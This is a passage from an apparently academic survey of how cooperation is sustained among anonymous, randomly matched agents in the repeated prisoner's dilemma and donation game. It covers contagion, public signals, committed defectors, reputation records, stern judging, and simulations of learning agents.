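Punishment spreads faster when agents see more than their own meeting. Suppose each of the four agents also sees the action of one agent chosen at random from outside its own meeting. After a single defection, each outsider has a 1/2 chance of noticing it at once, and any who miss it start defecting one round later. The contact rate drops to (1 − δ)(1 + δ/3), and the threshold from 0.69 to 0.58. If everyone sees everything, the cheat meets only one cooperator, so φ₁ = 1 − δ and the threshold is 0.5 for a group of any size, the same as for a fixed pair. Camera and Gioffré prove that wider observation never raises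 the threshold or makes victims less willing to punish, since a victim can do little to contain a defection that others have already seen.

Playing in larger groups has a similar effect. In *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, Duffy and Xie (2016) randomly divide 12 agents into groups of equal size every round, and each group plays an n-player prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.9, the contact rate is 0.295 when the agents play in pairs and 0.1 when all twelve play together. Cooperation becomes steadily easier to sustain as the groups grow if the agents are patient, but if they are less patient, an increase in group size can make it easier or harder.

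### When victims are too patient

The payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 make punishment easy because the temptation to defect against a cooperator is large. If T falls from 5 to 3.2, agents have much less reason to cheat, but victims also have much less reason to punish. With 20 agents and a temptation one tenth of R − P, Camera and Gioffré put the threshold for deterring cheats at δ = 0.48. At δ = 0.9, though, a victim that cooperates for one more round loses about 0.24 on average and gains about 0.63 by slowing the collapse of cooperation, so it will keep cooperating and the threat of punishment is not credible. Victims are willing to punish only if δ is below about 0.62, so plain contagion works in this game only when δ is between 0.48 and 0.62. With 100 very patient agents, P − S would have to be about 70 to make victims punish, which means a sucker's payoff of about −69.

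*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solved the problem by making the punishment milder. At the end of each round, everyone sees the same random number between 0 and 1. If it is above a cut-off q, all agents go back to cooperating, whatever has happened to them. An outbreak therefore survives each round with probability q, so δq replaces δ in both the cheat's loss from starting an outbreak and the victim's gain from containing it. In the example, agents with δ = 0.9 can set q = 0.6, which makes δq 0.54. This is high enough to deter cheats and low enough for victims to punish.

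The method works for any payoffs because, as Ellison proved, an agent's future loss from defecting shrinks as the number of other defectors grows. One more defector makes less difference when many are already spreading defection. Ellison could therefore choose q so that an agent is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting when everyone else cooperates, but strictly prefers to defect once someone else has defected.

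Agents can even replace the random number with a shared count of the rounds. They can treat rounds 1, 7, 13 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 8, 14 and so on as another, up to six games in all. A defection in round 1 then affects behaviour only from round 7, and the discount factor from one round of a game to its next is 0.9⁶ = 0.53, again between 0.48 and 0.62.

The public signal also limits the harm from mistakes. Under plain contagion, as under grim trigger, a single accidental defection destroys cooperation. Pei explains that with the signal, cooperation stays close to complete if agents defect by accident with a small enough probability, independently across agents and rounds. In the version without a signal, cooperation still breaks down eventually, although sufficiently patient agents who rarely make mistakes lose little as a result.

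### What fully rational agents can achieve

Contagion is specific to the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a player a higher immediate payoff. Pei gives a counterexample with buyers and sellers. A buyer gains 1 from an honest seller, loses 1 to a dishonest one and gets 0 by staying away. If a seller cheats her in the first round, she keeps buying because the next seller is still almost certainly honest, and she would miss out on a gain of 1 by staying away.

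Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, proved that in nearly all games, sufficiently patient anonymous agents can reach the same payoffs as if everyone's identity and actions became public after every round. The agents have no records, public signals or way to talk, so they communicate through their moves, at a fixed time and in a fixed order. To send a 1, the agent whose turn it is plays action A for a long stretch and then action B for an equally long stretch. To send a 0, it plays B first and then A. The others play B throughout. Each stretch is long enough for nearly all of them to meet the sender, and they can read the message from when they encounter A.

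The agents use these messages to check on one another. One agent picks a past round at random, and the others report what they did and saw in it. When two partners both cooperate, each reports mutual cooperation, so the total number of such reports must be even. If everyone except Bob sends an odd number of them, Bob and his partner both cooperated. The same count for mutual defection, together with the other reports, reveals what Bob did in all other cases. Nobody knows in advance which round will be picked, so the agents face the threat of a check in every round.

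Deb and colleagues consider this far too complicated to describe how anyone behaves, and treat the theorem as a benchmark. If patient agents can in principle cooperate without ratings, credit bureaus or guilds, then the case for such institutions must be that agents are impatient or that they need something simpler and more robust. Like other folk theorems, theirs fixes N before δ, so a large population may need a δ extremely close to 1.

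### A few agents who always defect

All of these results assume that every agent is rational and that everyone knows it. Ellison warned that one "crazy" agent who always defected would stop contagion from sustaining cooperation. Victims punish because defecting becomes more attractive once somebody else is already defecting. If the agents know that one of them always defects, defecting is more attractive from the first round, and a public signal for forgiving past defections doesn't change that.

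Sugaya and Wolitzky proved a much more general result that covers every strategy anonymous agents could use, including the elaborate one of Deb and colleagues. Suppose some agents are committed to always defecting, and the others are uncertain how many there are. Suppose also that the distribution of that number is smooth, meaning roughly that n committed defectors are about as likely as n + 1, as when each agent in a large population is committed with an independent probability of 5%. Then, as the population grows, rational agents almost always defect in every equilibrium. Extra patience doesn't change this, even if δ rises so fast that (1 − δ)N goes to zero.

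The proof is based on what would happen if one rational agent imitated a committed defector. To everyone else, a population with n committed defectors and one imitator looks exactly like one with n + 1 committed defectors. Because n and n + 1 committed defectors are about equally likely, the imitation hardly changes how the others behave on average. Imitation cannot be profitable in equilibrium, so committed defectors must earn hardly more than rational agents. But in any round in which a rational agent cooperates, a defector in the same population earns distinctly more. Rational agents must therefore seldom cooperate.

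The argument also limits how often rational agents can cooperate. Let Δ be the probability of the most likely number of committed defectors among an agent's N − 1 potential partners, assuming that agents are committed independently. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and a large population, rational agents cooperate in at most a fraction 6Δ of rounds. If each agent is committed with probability 5%, this bound is 35% of rounds with 1,000 agents and 11% with 10,000. With 100 agents it imposes no limit, because 6Δ is above 1. In general, the bound restricts cooperation only when the expected number of committed defectors is at least about six, so the theorem does not rule out cooperation in a population with only one or two.

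The two theorems therefore differ in whether they assume that everyone is known to be rational. The negative result depends on uncertainty about the number of committed defectors, not just on their presence. If the agents know that there are exactly fifty, Δ equals 1 and the bound is empty, because a fifty-first defector would be noticed. When the number is uncertain, an agent can cheat without being noticed. In large populations of people, firms or programs, that uncertainty seems much more plausible than universal rationality, so the negative result looks like the better guide there.

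### Learners that explore

A learner that explores is not strictly a committed defector. Its stray defections are independent of each other, so Ellison's public signal can absorb them, and the theorem of Sugaya and Wolitzky does not cover them. But its anonymous partners cannot tell whether one agent or many are defecting, so only the total number of defections in the population matters to them. Twenty learners who each stray in 5% of rounds produce an average of one defection a round, as many as a single committed defector. A thousand learners produce the same number if each strays in 0.1% of rounds. As with a committed defector, punishment does not stop these defections.

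Under plain contagion, if 20 agents each explore in only 1% of rounds, the first stray defection comes after five or six rounds on average, and about six rounds later nearly everyone is defecting for good. With Ellison's signal and q = 0.6, cooperation would be about 90% when agents explore in 1% of rounds and about three quarters when they explore in 5%, by a rough calculation. This assumes that the agents keep to the strategy, which learners may have no reason to do when defections are so common.

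A Q-learner that has settled on defecting resembles a committed defector more literally. It keeps defecting after the signal for everyone to start afresh, unless its table of estimates takes account of the signal and it has already found that cooperating pays in that situation. If each learner independently has some probability of ending up in this state, the number of such learners is smooth in the sense the theorem requires.

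### How far names help

Agents who recognise each other can keep a committed defector from spoiling their other relationships. If each pair plays its own grim trigger, a defector loses only its own partners' cooperation, and rational pairs continue to cooperate. But pairs need a long horizon for this to work. An earlier version of the same work, Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), shows that no strategy based on players' identities can entirely remove this requirement. When there may be committed defectors, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is impossible if the group size N is so large that (1 − δ)√N is also large, even though everyone sees whom they are playing. A community can avoid this limit by splitting into smaller groups, but its members then give up the gains from dealing with outsiders.

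When many agents share one project, being able to identify each other may not help them cooperate at all. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) prove in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that large populations cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some members never contribute, even when the group can reward particular individuals with money.

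## Theory: how much a record of past conduct must hold

Under the contagion strategy, a cheat suffers only once defection has spread through the community, and everyone else suffers too. A record of past conduct can direct the punishment at the cheat alone. Suppose every agent carries a record that each new partner reads before playing, and nobody cooperates with an agent who has defected without good cause. New partners can then punish a cheat, even if the same two agents never meet twice.

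### The c/b condition

In the donation game with both players as donors, an agent with a clean record earns b − c in every round, or (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. If it refuses to donate once, it gets b in that round and nothing afterwards. Keeping the record clean is at least as good when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

A fixed pair faces the same threshold. It doesn't depend on the meeting probability p or the number of agents N, because whomever the agent meets next carries out the punishment. Wolitzky makes the general point that in repeated games where everyone sees everything, the discount factor required for cooperation need not rise with the size of the group.

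Here δ is the chance that an agent plays again with anyone. Suppose there are 50 agents, one pair plays in each round, and the chance of another round is always 0.99. A given pair is unlikely to meet again, but each agent has about a 0.8 chance of playing somebody again. This 0.8 is the δ to compare with c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. Hübner and colleagues give the same condition for indirect reciprocity without errors, but express it in terms of the chance that a given pair meets again.

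Agents who punish a cheat also defect, so a record that shows only their defections makes them look like cheats. Wolitzky describes a one-bit record that avoids this problem. An agent is Good if, in every past meeting, either both players cooperated or both defected, and Bad otherwise. Two Good agents cooperate, and any other pair defects. A Good agent expects a Bad one to defect, so defecting earns it more and also keeps its record Good. If it cheats a Good agent, it gains T − R once but loses R − P in every later round.

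Under this record, the victim of a cheat turns Bad along with the cheat. This does no harm while nobody cheats, but if agents sometimes make mistakes, more and more of them end up Bad. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, proved that records showing both players' actions can still sustain cooperation when agents live long and errors are rare. Their construction lets agents in bad standing earn back good standing.

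### Records of an agent's own actions

Many records leave out what the partner did. A seller's eBay rating, for instance, reflects only the seller's conduct. Let V be how much more an agent earns in future interactions if its record shows that it cooperated in this one rather than defected. If the record shows only the agent's own actions, V is the same whoever the partner was. The agent will cooperate with a cooperator only if V is at least T − R, the gain from defecting against one. It will defect against a defector only if V is at most P − S, the gain from defecting against a defector. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, V would have to be at least 2 and at most 1, which is impossible.

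So with these payoffs no strict equilibrium supports cooperation. (In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates does worse.) In the donation game, the standard game of the reputation literature, both gains equal c, so V must be exactly c, and agents are then indifferent between helping and refusing. The donation game is therefore on the boundary between games where such records can work and games where they cannot.

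Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, worked out what these records can do beyond that boundary. Their population is infinite, and newcomers steadily replace agents who leave. Each agent's record counts its defections, and now and then an act of cooperation goes down as a defection by mistake. An agent is in good standing while its count is below a limit K, and two agents cooperate only if both are in good standing. To state the result, the paper measures both gains from defecting in units of R − P:

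g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P).

As lifetimes grow long and errors rare, this strategy can sustain cooperation only if g < l/(1 + l). At most a share l/(1 + l) of agents can then remain in good standing.

Both conditions arise because punishing spoils the punisher's record. An agent one entry short of the limit cooperates with each good partner it meets, then defects against the first bad one and loses its own standing. If μ is the share of the population in good standing, the agent can expect μ/(1 − μ) good meetings before that happens, each worth R − P more than mutual defection. If μ/(1 − μ) exceeded l, the agent would rather let the bad partner exploit it, and lose l, than lose its standing. Hence μ can be at most l/(1 + l). A newcomer, by contrast, is tempted to cheat because it has K entries to spare and could use them to do so. To deter it, μ has to exceed g.

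With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −4, for example, g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, so at most 71% of agents can be in good standing. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and the condition fails, as it does for every donation game. The limit K also needs tuning. If it is too low, errors alone push nearly all long-lived agents into bad standing. If it is too high, newcomers can cheat for a long time without penalty.

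More elaborate own-action records can support more cooperation. In their 2021 paper, Clark and colleagues show that nearly everyone can cooperate if l is far enough above g, or if l is only slightly above g and the temptation is small. In the first case, the equilibrium relies on "supercooperators", agents who must cooperate because of their record, even with a partner who is about to defect. Their presence prevents too many agents from ending up in permanent bad standing. If neither condition holds, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that passes the paper's robustness tests.

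The obstacle disappears if agents can punish by leaving the interaction. Wolitzky describes a prisoner's dilemma with an exit option. If either player exits, both receive a payoff between those for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R). An agent who expects its partner to cooperate has no reason to leave, so the record can ignore exits and count only defections. Agents can then punish without damaging their own records, and the records don't need to include whom they punished.

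### A few observations of a stranger

Often no one keeps a full record of past conduct, and an agent hears only scattered reports about a new partner. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models this by letting each agent see k actions drawn at random from its partner's whole past. The model assumes an infinite population of extremely patient agents, a small fraction of whom follow fixed strategies whatever the payoffs.

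If T − R is larger than P − S, always defecting is the only equilibrium that remains when these committed agents are present, however large k is. An agent seen to defect often is more likely to defect again. But with these payoffs, agents gain most from defecting against partners who will cooperate, so payoff-maximising agents would, if anything, be more willing to cooperate with those who have bad histories. An agent that always defects would then receive at least as much cooperation as the others, without giving up payoff by cooperating itself. This explains why cooperation fails in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 even if everyone can inspect a thousand past actions.

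If P − S is larger than T − R, two observed actions are enough to sustain cooperation. Agents cooperate with a partner whose sample shows no defections, defect with some intermediate probability if it shows one, and always defect if it shows two or more. The intermediate probability adjusts until the immediate gain from defecting equals the later loss from having a defection on one's record. Agents then strictly prefer to cooperate after seeing no defections and to defect after seeing two. With only one observed action (k = 1), the rule still works if T − R is no larger than R − P. If T − R is larger, an agent that always defects escapes punishment too often.

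With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −4, random sampling gives almost full cooperation, compared with 71% under the strategy with a limit K. This comparison slightly favors random sampling, because Heller and Mohlin's result assumes arbitrarily patient agents and a vanishingly small share of committed agents.

Heller and Mohlin also vary what agents can see, and more information does not always help. Suppose observers learn only whether a past meeting ended in conflict, meaning that at least one agent defected. To deter cheating, each defection must lead to an average of (T − R)/(R − S) defections by later partners. But a conflict counts against the victim as well as the cheat, so it leads to twice that number. If the ratio is above 1/2, each conflict causes more than one new conflict and cooperation collapses. This happens with the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where the ratio is 2/3. In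 the donation game the ratio is c/b, so cooperation survives when b is more than twice c.

Showing observers both players' actions leaves this condition unchanged. The arrangement that works in every prisoner's dilemma shows them less, only what their partner did in meetings where its opponent cooperated, and nothing about meetings where the opponent defected. Observers therefore never see anyone punish a defector, so doing so can't harm the punisher, whatever the payoffs.

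### One bit, seen once

Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, reduce the record to a single mark, called a stigma. Each agent plays twice, first as a newcomer against a veteran and then as a veteran against a newcomer. A newcomer who defects against a cooperating veteran is marked, and only its next partner sees the mark. A share π of agents are honest, meaning they cooperate with unmarked partners and defect against marked ones. The others maximise their payoffs, so they always defect as veterans, when they have no later game to consider.

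Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. An agent who cheats a cooperator by defecting gets T, and the cooperator loses ℓ. This loss varies between agents from 0 to 1, and only the agent itself knows its ℓ. Suppose that all newcomers cooperate with unmarked veterans. A newcomer who cheats an honest veteran gets T now but not later, because its next partner will defect. If it cooperates, it gets 1 now and T later. So a newcomer who cooperates ends up with 1 more than if it had defected when the veteran is honest, and ℓ less when the veteran is not. Even a newcomer whose ℓ is 1 therefore cooperates when the probability π that the veteran is honest is at least 1/2.

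If the payoff-maximising newcomers all defect instead, a clean record is worth less, because only honest newcomers will reward it. Its value is πT, and defecting is still the better choice if π is at most 1 − 1/T. With T = 3, both outcomes are possible when π is between 1/2 and 2/3, and which one a population reaches depends on what agents expect. At π = 0.55, payoff-maximising newcomers move towards cooperation if they expect more than about 45% of their kind to cooperate with unmarked veterans. At π = 0.6, this threshold falls to 24%. More honest agents therefore make cooperation easier to start, even when there are too few of them to rule out the bad outcome.

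The single bit works because it depends on both players' actions. Defecting against a defector adds no stigma, so there is no punisher's dilemma. The bit must also last until the agent's next meeting. If stigmas are sometimes erased before then, the incentive to cooperate weakens, and if they always are, every payoff-maximising agent defects.

A coarse record can support cooperation better than a detailed one. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see whether a borrower defaulted in each of the last T periods. A borrower whose only default happened exactly T periods ago is about to have a clean record and so has a strong incentive to repay, which makes lenders willing to lend to it. The oldest period in the record therefore doesn't deter default. The same reasoning then applies to the next-oldest period, and so on until nothing in the record deters default. If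 lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in those T periods, they can't identify borrowers with old defaults, and lending continues.

### Records that agents can edit

All of this assumes that agents cannot tamper with their own records. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, found that no strict equilibrium supports cooperation if records show only an agent's own actions and agents can erase their records. Pei examines a subtler form of tampering, in which after each meeting an agent sees the signal its action produced and decides whether to disclose or delete it. The agent cannot invent signals, and its partners do not know how many it has deleted. Pei's motivating example is restaurants that pay customers to remove bad reviews.

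If agents live long enough, they almost always defect. An agent can always defect, delete the evidence and continue with the record it already had, so the value of its future never falls. It will cooperate only if doing so raises that value each time, and the value has an upper limit. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and δ = 0.9, it can range from 10 to 50. Each act of cooperation lowers the agent's immediate payoff by at least 1, so it must raise the value of its future by at least 1/0.9. An agent will therefore cooperate at most 36 times on average, which is less than 4% of its meetings if it lives a thousand rounds.

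Greater patience raises the limit of 36, because more patient agents have more to gain from good prospects, but Pei shows that it doesn't sustain cooperation. Either agents with poor prospects rarely cooperate, or they cooperate often, soon reach the best prospects available, and then defect for the rest of their lives. In the second case, most agents in a long-lived population would already be defecting.

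Agents with intermediate lifespans can do better if T − R exceeds P − S, the case where ordinary own-action records fail. Pei's construction divides agents into juniors, who have never cooperated, and seniors, who have cooperated at least once and kept the evidence. Seniors defect against everyone. Juniors cooperate with seniors, but only sometimes with other juniors. Juniors accept this because they give up less by cooperating with a defector (P − S) than with a cooperator (T − R), and because they will become seniors themselves. If agents live too long, there are too few juniors to cooperate with all the seniors. When P − S is at least as large as T − R, Pei finds no cooperation in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs.

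An agent can erase its record by changing its name. Others then can't hold its payoff below a newcomer's, so newcomers have to be treated badly to deter cheating. Wolitzky describes a scheme by Friedman and Resnick in which newcomers always cooperate while established agents sometimes defect against them. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name has to go through this treatment again. If honest agents also make occasional mistakes, the scheme limits average payoffs, however patient the agents are.

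### From image scoring to stern judging

Evolutionary biologists also encountered the punisher's dilemma, but in models where successful strategies spread by imitation or inheritance rather than being chosen by rational agents. In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund proposed an early and influential rule called image scoring. Each agent has a score that rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and agents help only those whose score is high enough.

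Suppose Alice meets Bob, who has a low score. Refusing to help him saves her c but lowers her own score. Bob's score changes neither c nor the drop in hers, so if protecting her reputation is worth c when she meets a partner with a high score, it is also worth c when she meets Bob, and she does better to help him. When everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes low scorers by refusing them help, and refusing to help becomes profitable again.

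The repair is to judge an action by who received it. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated competition between groups with different assessment rules and found that selection led to this one:

| Recipient's reputation | Donor's action | Donor's new reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Helps | Good |
| Good | Refuses | Bad |
| Bad | Helps | Bad |
| Bad | Refuses | Good |

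Alice now saves c by refusing Bob and keeps her good reputation. Stern judging also lets a bad agent become good again by helping one good partner. If everyone agrees on reputations, this quick recovery does not weaken deterrence. An agent that refuses a good partner saves c but loses b in the next round, when it regains its good reputation by helping. Refusing is therefore unprofitable when δb ≥ c, which is again the condition δ ≥ c/b.

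Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that work. In their model, reputations are good or bad, everyone agrees on them, and an assessment rule can depend on the donor's action and the reputations of both donor and recipient. There are 256 possible assessment rules and 16 ways of acting on the reputations. They found eight successful combinations, now known as the leading eight. In all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, refusing a good recipient earns a bad one, and a good donor can refuse a bad recipient without losing its good reputation. They differ on the three remaining cases: a good donor that helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor that helps or refuses one. Stern judging is one of the two whose assessments do not depend on the donor's previous reputation.

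Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) showed in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* that a rule need not consider the recipient's reputation if it punishes a random share of refusals. Under their generous scoring, agents always help a partner who helped last time and sometimes help one who refused. They set the rate of forgiveness so that the expected loss from a refusal equals the cost it saved. With 50 agents, a 0.99 chance of another round, b = 3 and c = 1, this means punishing about 42% of refusals. Every strategy, however complex, earns the same against a population that follows the rule, so agents who stop punishing are at no disadvantage.

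### When observers disagree

Stern judging fixes incentives by making each reputation depend on another, so it is fragile when observers form their opinions separately. Suppose Alice and Carol watch Bob refuse to help Dave. If both think Dave is good, both condemn Bob. If Alice thinks Dave is good and Carol thinks he is bad, Alice condemns Bob and Carol approves of him. They now disagree about Bob too, so they will also disagree about anyone who later helps Bob or refuses to help him.

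Let x be the probability that two observers disagree about a given agent, and let e be the probability that exactly one of them misreads an action. If they agree about the recipient, they will disagree about the donor only when one misreads. If they disagree about the recipient, they will disagree about the donor unless one misreads. After one more assessment, the probability is therefore

x(1 − e) + (1 − x)e.

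For any error rate above zero, x moves towards 1/2. If each observer misreads 1% of actions, e is about 2%. If observers start in full agreement, x reaches 25% after about 17 assessments of each agent and 43% after 50.

At x = 1/2, reputations carry no information. A donor helps those it considers good, so an observer approves of the donor only if the two agree about the recipient, which they do half the time. An agent that refuses everybody also gets approval half the time, from observers who think its recipient bad, so it keeps the payoff it would have given up by helping and its reputation is no worse. Disagreement spreads because the rule judges donors by their recipients' reputations, which is also how it solves the punisher's dilemma. Errors don't accumulate under an own-action rule such as generous scoring, because a misread action affects one opinion and the next action replaces it.

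A central register of reputations is the most direct remedy, because everyone then shares the same errors. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) considers agents that align their opinions with one another. The calculation above suggests that they do not need to do this often. If two observers compare opinions after one assessment in five and agree on one, x levels off at about 7% instead of 50%. This assumes that gossip is honest, but as Schmid and colleagues point out, defectors have every reason to stop others from learning what they did.

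Another approach uses rules that tolerate the disagreement. Hübner and colleagues proved that generous rules can sustain full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, even with private opinions, provided that agents are likely enough to meet again and errors are few enough. Outside the donation game, such rules must depend on what the partner's last opponent did as well as what the partner did. One rule they tested for the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 always cooperates with a partner who cooperated last time. It cooperates with probability 0.33 if the partner defected against a cooperator, and 0.67 if the partner defected against a defector. The rule depends on actions, not reputations, so disagreements do not build on one another. But, as with generous scoring, agents who deviate do no worse than the rest.

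Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) note in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* that individuals in earlier models tend to ignore untrustworthy outside information and rely on their own experience. This protects them from unreliable gossip, but agents who seldom meet have little experience of one another.

### Own experience or reputation

Schmid and colleagues built their framework to compare the two sources of information directly. In each round, chance picks two of n agents to play a donation game. Everyone else watches, and each onlooker misreads each player's action with probability ε. Some agents respond only to how a partner last treated them, others to the partner's last action towards anyone, and others to a mixture. Here δ is the chance that the same pair meets again. The threshold for own experience is c/b, and errors raise the one for reputation to

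c/(b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

Reputation has a lower threshold than own experience when ε is below (1 − c/b)/2, which is 1/3 for b = 3 and c = 1. With 50 agents and a 0.99 chance of another round, reputation can support cooperation until onlookers misread about 30% of what they see. Combining the two sources never makes cooperation possible where neither could support it alone. If agents misread their own meetings as often as those of others, own experience never supports cooperation where reputation can't.

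These thresholds only give the conditions for cooperation to last. To see whether it would arise, Schmid and colleagues simulated populations of 50 agents, all defecting at first. Agents copied successful strategies, occasionally tried random ones, and could choose which source to use. The benefit of cooperation was five times its cost.

| Chance that a pair meets again | Third-party actions misread | What evolved |
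|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | Mostly defection |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | Cooperation, mostly through reputation |
| 0.999 | 1% | Cooperation, mostly through own experience |

The first row shows that a population may not reach a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. With these payoffs, own experience can support cooperation at a δ of only 0.2, and reputation can do so at less than 0.01, yet the population did not learn to cooperate at δ = 0.3. The second row is some way from the case of strangers who almost never meet, since a pair can expect ten meetings at δ = 0.9.

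When pairs met very often, relying on one's own experience did better than relying on reputation, even if onlookers made no mistakes. Reputation is good at containing defectors because everyone learns of a defection at once, but it is poor at getting cooperation started. The first few agents who help only those with good reputations mostly meet defectors and refuse them. If reputation depends only on an agent's own actions, these refusals give them bad reputations, so they then refuse each other too. Two agents who rely on their own experience cooperate with each other from their first meeting, whatever the rest of the population does.

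For the same reason, cooperation based on reputation suffers more when agents often try new strategies. It fell steeply once the population averaged about one random experiment per generation, because cooperative strategies no longer formed a large enough majority, while cooperation based on agents' own experience barely changed as experiments became more frequent. Learners that keep exploring face much the same problem, and they must discover the value of a good reputation while their partners are still experimenting.

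## Simulations: learners with no reputation to go by

Without records or gossip, a learner has to find out from its own payoffs whether cooperation is worthwhile. Rare meetings reduce the reward for cooperating and make the remaining reward harder for a learner to notice.

### Three obstacles

Suppose 20 agents pair off at random each round with the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. Alice is a learner, and all her partners recognise her and play tit-for-tat. If she cooperates with Bob instead of defecting, she gives up 2 now, but he cooperates at their next meeting, which is worth 3 to her if she cooperates again. At δ = 0.98 the effective discount factor between their meetings is 0.72, so Bob's reply is worth 2.16 today, more than the 2 she gives up. But the reply comes 19 rounds later on average, after other partners have responded to other things Alice did. She therefore has to work out which past action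 led to each payoff, a problem known as credit assignment.

A simple Q-learner fails at this completely. Let Alice's "situation" be the last move she saw. She and Bob move simultaneously, so her next situation is the same whether she cooperates or defects. Her update therefore adds the same future value to both actions, and their values in her table differ only by the immediate gain from defecting. If the situation also includes her own last move, she can detect a little more, because her next partner is Bob again with probability 1/19. That chance is worth 0.98 × 3/19, or about 0.15, but she gives up 2 by cooperating.

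Alice could keep a separate table for each partner, which would let her connect Bob's replies with her own moves. But each table would get one update every 19 rounds on average, and Bob would keep learning from everyone else in the meantime, so what Alice learned about him may be out of date by the time she can use it. Suppose Bob revises a single estimate after every round with a learning rate of 0.05. Each revision keeps 95% of the old value, so after 19 rounds he retains 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, of the estimate he had when he last met Alice. Under random matching the average is 50%, because some pairs meet again quickly. Real learners have several estimates and revise only the one they have just used, so these figures illustrate the size of the problem and are not simulation results.

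Exploration makes the problem worse because a random defection looks like cheating. Suppose Alice has never met Bob and thinks he is equally likely to have settled on cooperating or on defecting. He plays the other action 5% of the time. If he defects at their first meeting, she should now be 95% sure that he is a defector. A single act of cooperation would bring her back to even odds. A fixed partner could cooperate in the next round, but Alice has to wait 19 rounds on average to meet Bob again, and she may have given up on him by then.

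### Q-learners in fixed pairs

Exploration matters even when two learners meet in every round. Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate, and ran 100 games of a million rounds for each. Schaefer counted a pair as cooperative only if it recovered from mutual defection and neither player was exploited, cooperating while the other defected, more than half the time. This definition excludes grim trigger. Most of the cooperative pairs always cooperated, played win-stay-lose-shift, or alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

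Schaefer's predictor treats the population of the replicator dynamics as a ball on a hill between two valleys, full cooperation and full defection. Cooperative strategies start to appear when the depth of the cooperation valley, divided by the depth of the defection valley, reaches

δ/(1 − δ) × K × ε.

Here ε is the exploration rate and K is a constant that Schaefer fitted to the simulations for each learning rate. For a given learning rate, doubling the exploration rate therefore doubles the advantage that cooperation needs. With learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1, Kε ranged from about 0.3 to 140. The frontier was sharp where grim trigger was comfortably an equilibrium and blurred where it was barely one. The learners' cooperation rates had a correlation above 0.8 with those of people in 24 laboratory treatments.

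Replacing δ with the effective discount factor gives a rough estimate of how much exploration a pair can tolerate. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and δ = 0.97, a fixed pair clears the frontier as long as Kε is below about 3,900, far above any value in the simulations. A pair among 20 agents clears it only if Kε is below about 1.5. The exact figures mean little, because these payoffs lie just outside the range Schaefer covered and the pair among 20 agents falls in the blurred region. But the gap between the figures is so wide that it probably remains despite these problems.

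### When changing partners helps

In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) found that learners who keep changing partners do better than fixed pairs, although all this suggests they should do worse. They simulated 1,000 learners with the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. Each learner's strategy was a set of probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two partners played a repeated game, and then each adjusted its strategy slightly in the direction that would most have raised its own payoff against that partner, a method called gradient ascent.

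Learners that kept the same partner mostly ended up defecting, with an average payoff close to 1. When learners drew a new partner from the whole population before every adjustment, the average fell at first and then climbed to 3, the payoff for full cooperation, even though each learner adjusted only to raise its own payoff.

This happens because the learners start with a variety of strategies. Most drift towards defection, because the typical partner doesn't reciprocate. A few stay close to tit-for-tat, and against them even a habitual defector does better by cooperating more. The defector adjusts a little and keeps the change when it meets its next partner. Two defectors in a fixed pair never meet a partner who makes cooperation worthwhile. Changing partners doesn't help either if the whole population starts out always defecting. Small groups were also unreliable, but in large ones the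 number of adjustments each learner needed did not keep growing with the population.

So learners can discover cooperation even if they almost never meet the same partner twice. However, each encounter in this model lasts 10,000 rounds on average, and the learner calculates its adjustment from the partner's actual strategy. Partners respond in the next round, so credit assignment is easy and nobody's knowledge has time to become outdated. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin leave open what happens when the games are shorter.

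### Fast and slow learners

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found another way for a population to escape defection. Their learners also use gradient ascent, but each strategy consists of only two numbers: reciprocity, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates, and forgiveness, the probability of cooperating after the partner defects. In every learning step, all 2,500 agents play an endless donation game with everyone, then adjust their strategies at the same time.

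A selfish learner gains by cooperating more only if her partner's cooperation depends enough on hers. Let r be Bob's reciprocity minus his forgiveness. If Alice raises her long-run rate of cooperation, Bob's rate rises by r times as much. For each extra unit of cooperation she loses c and gains br, so she benefits only if r exceeds c/b. With b = 2c, as in most of the simulations, Bob has to be more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection.

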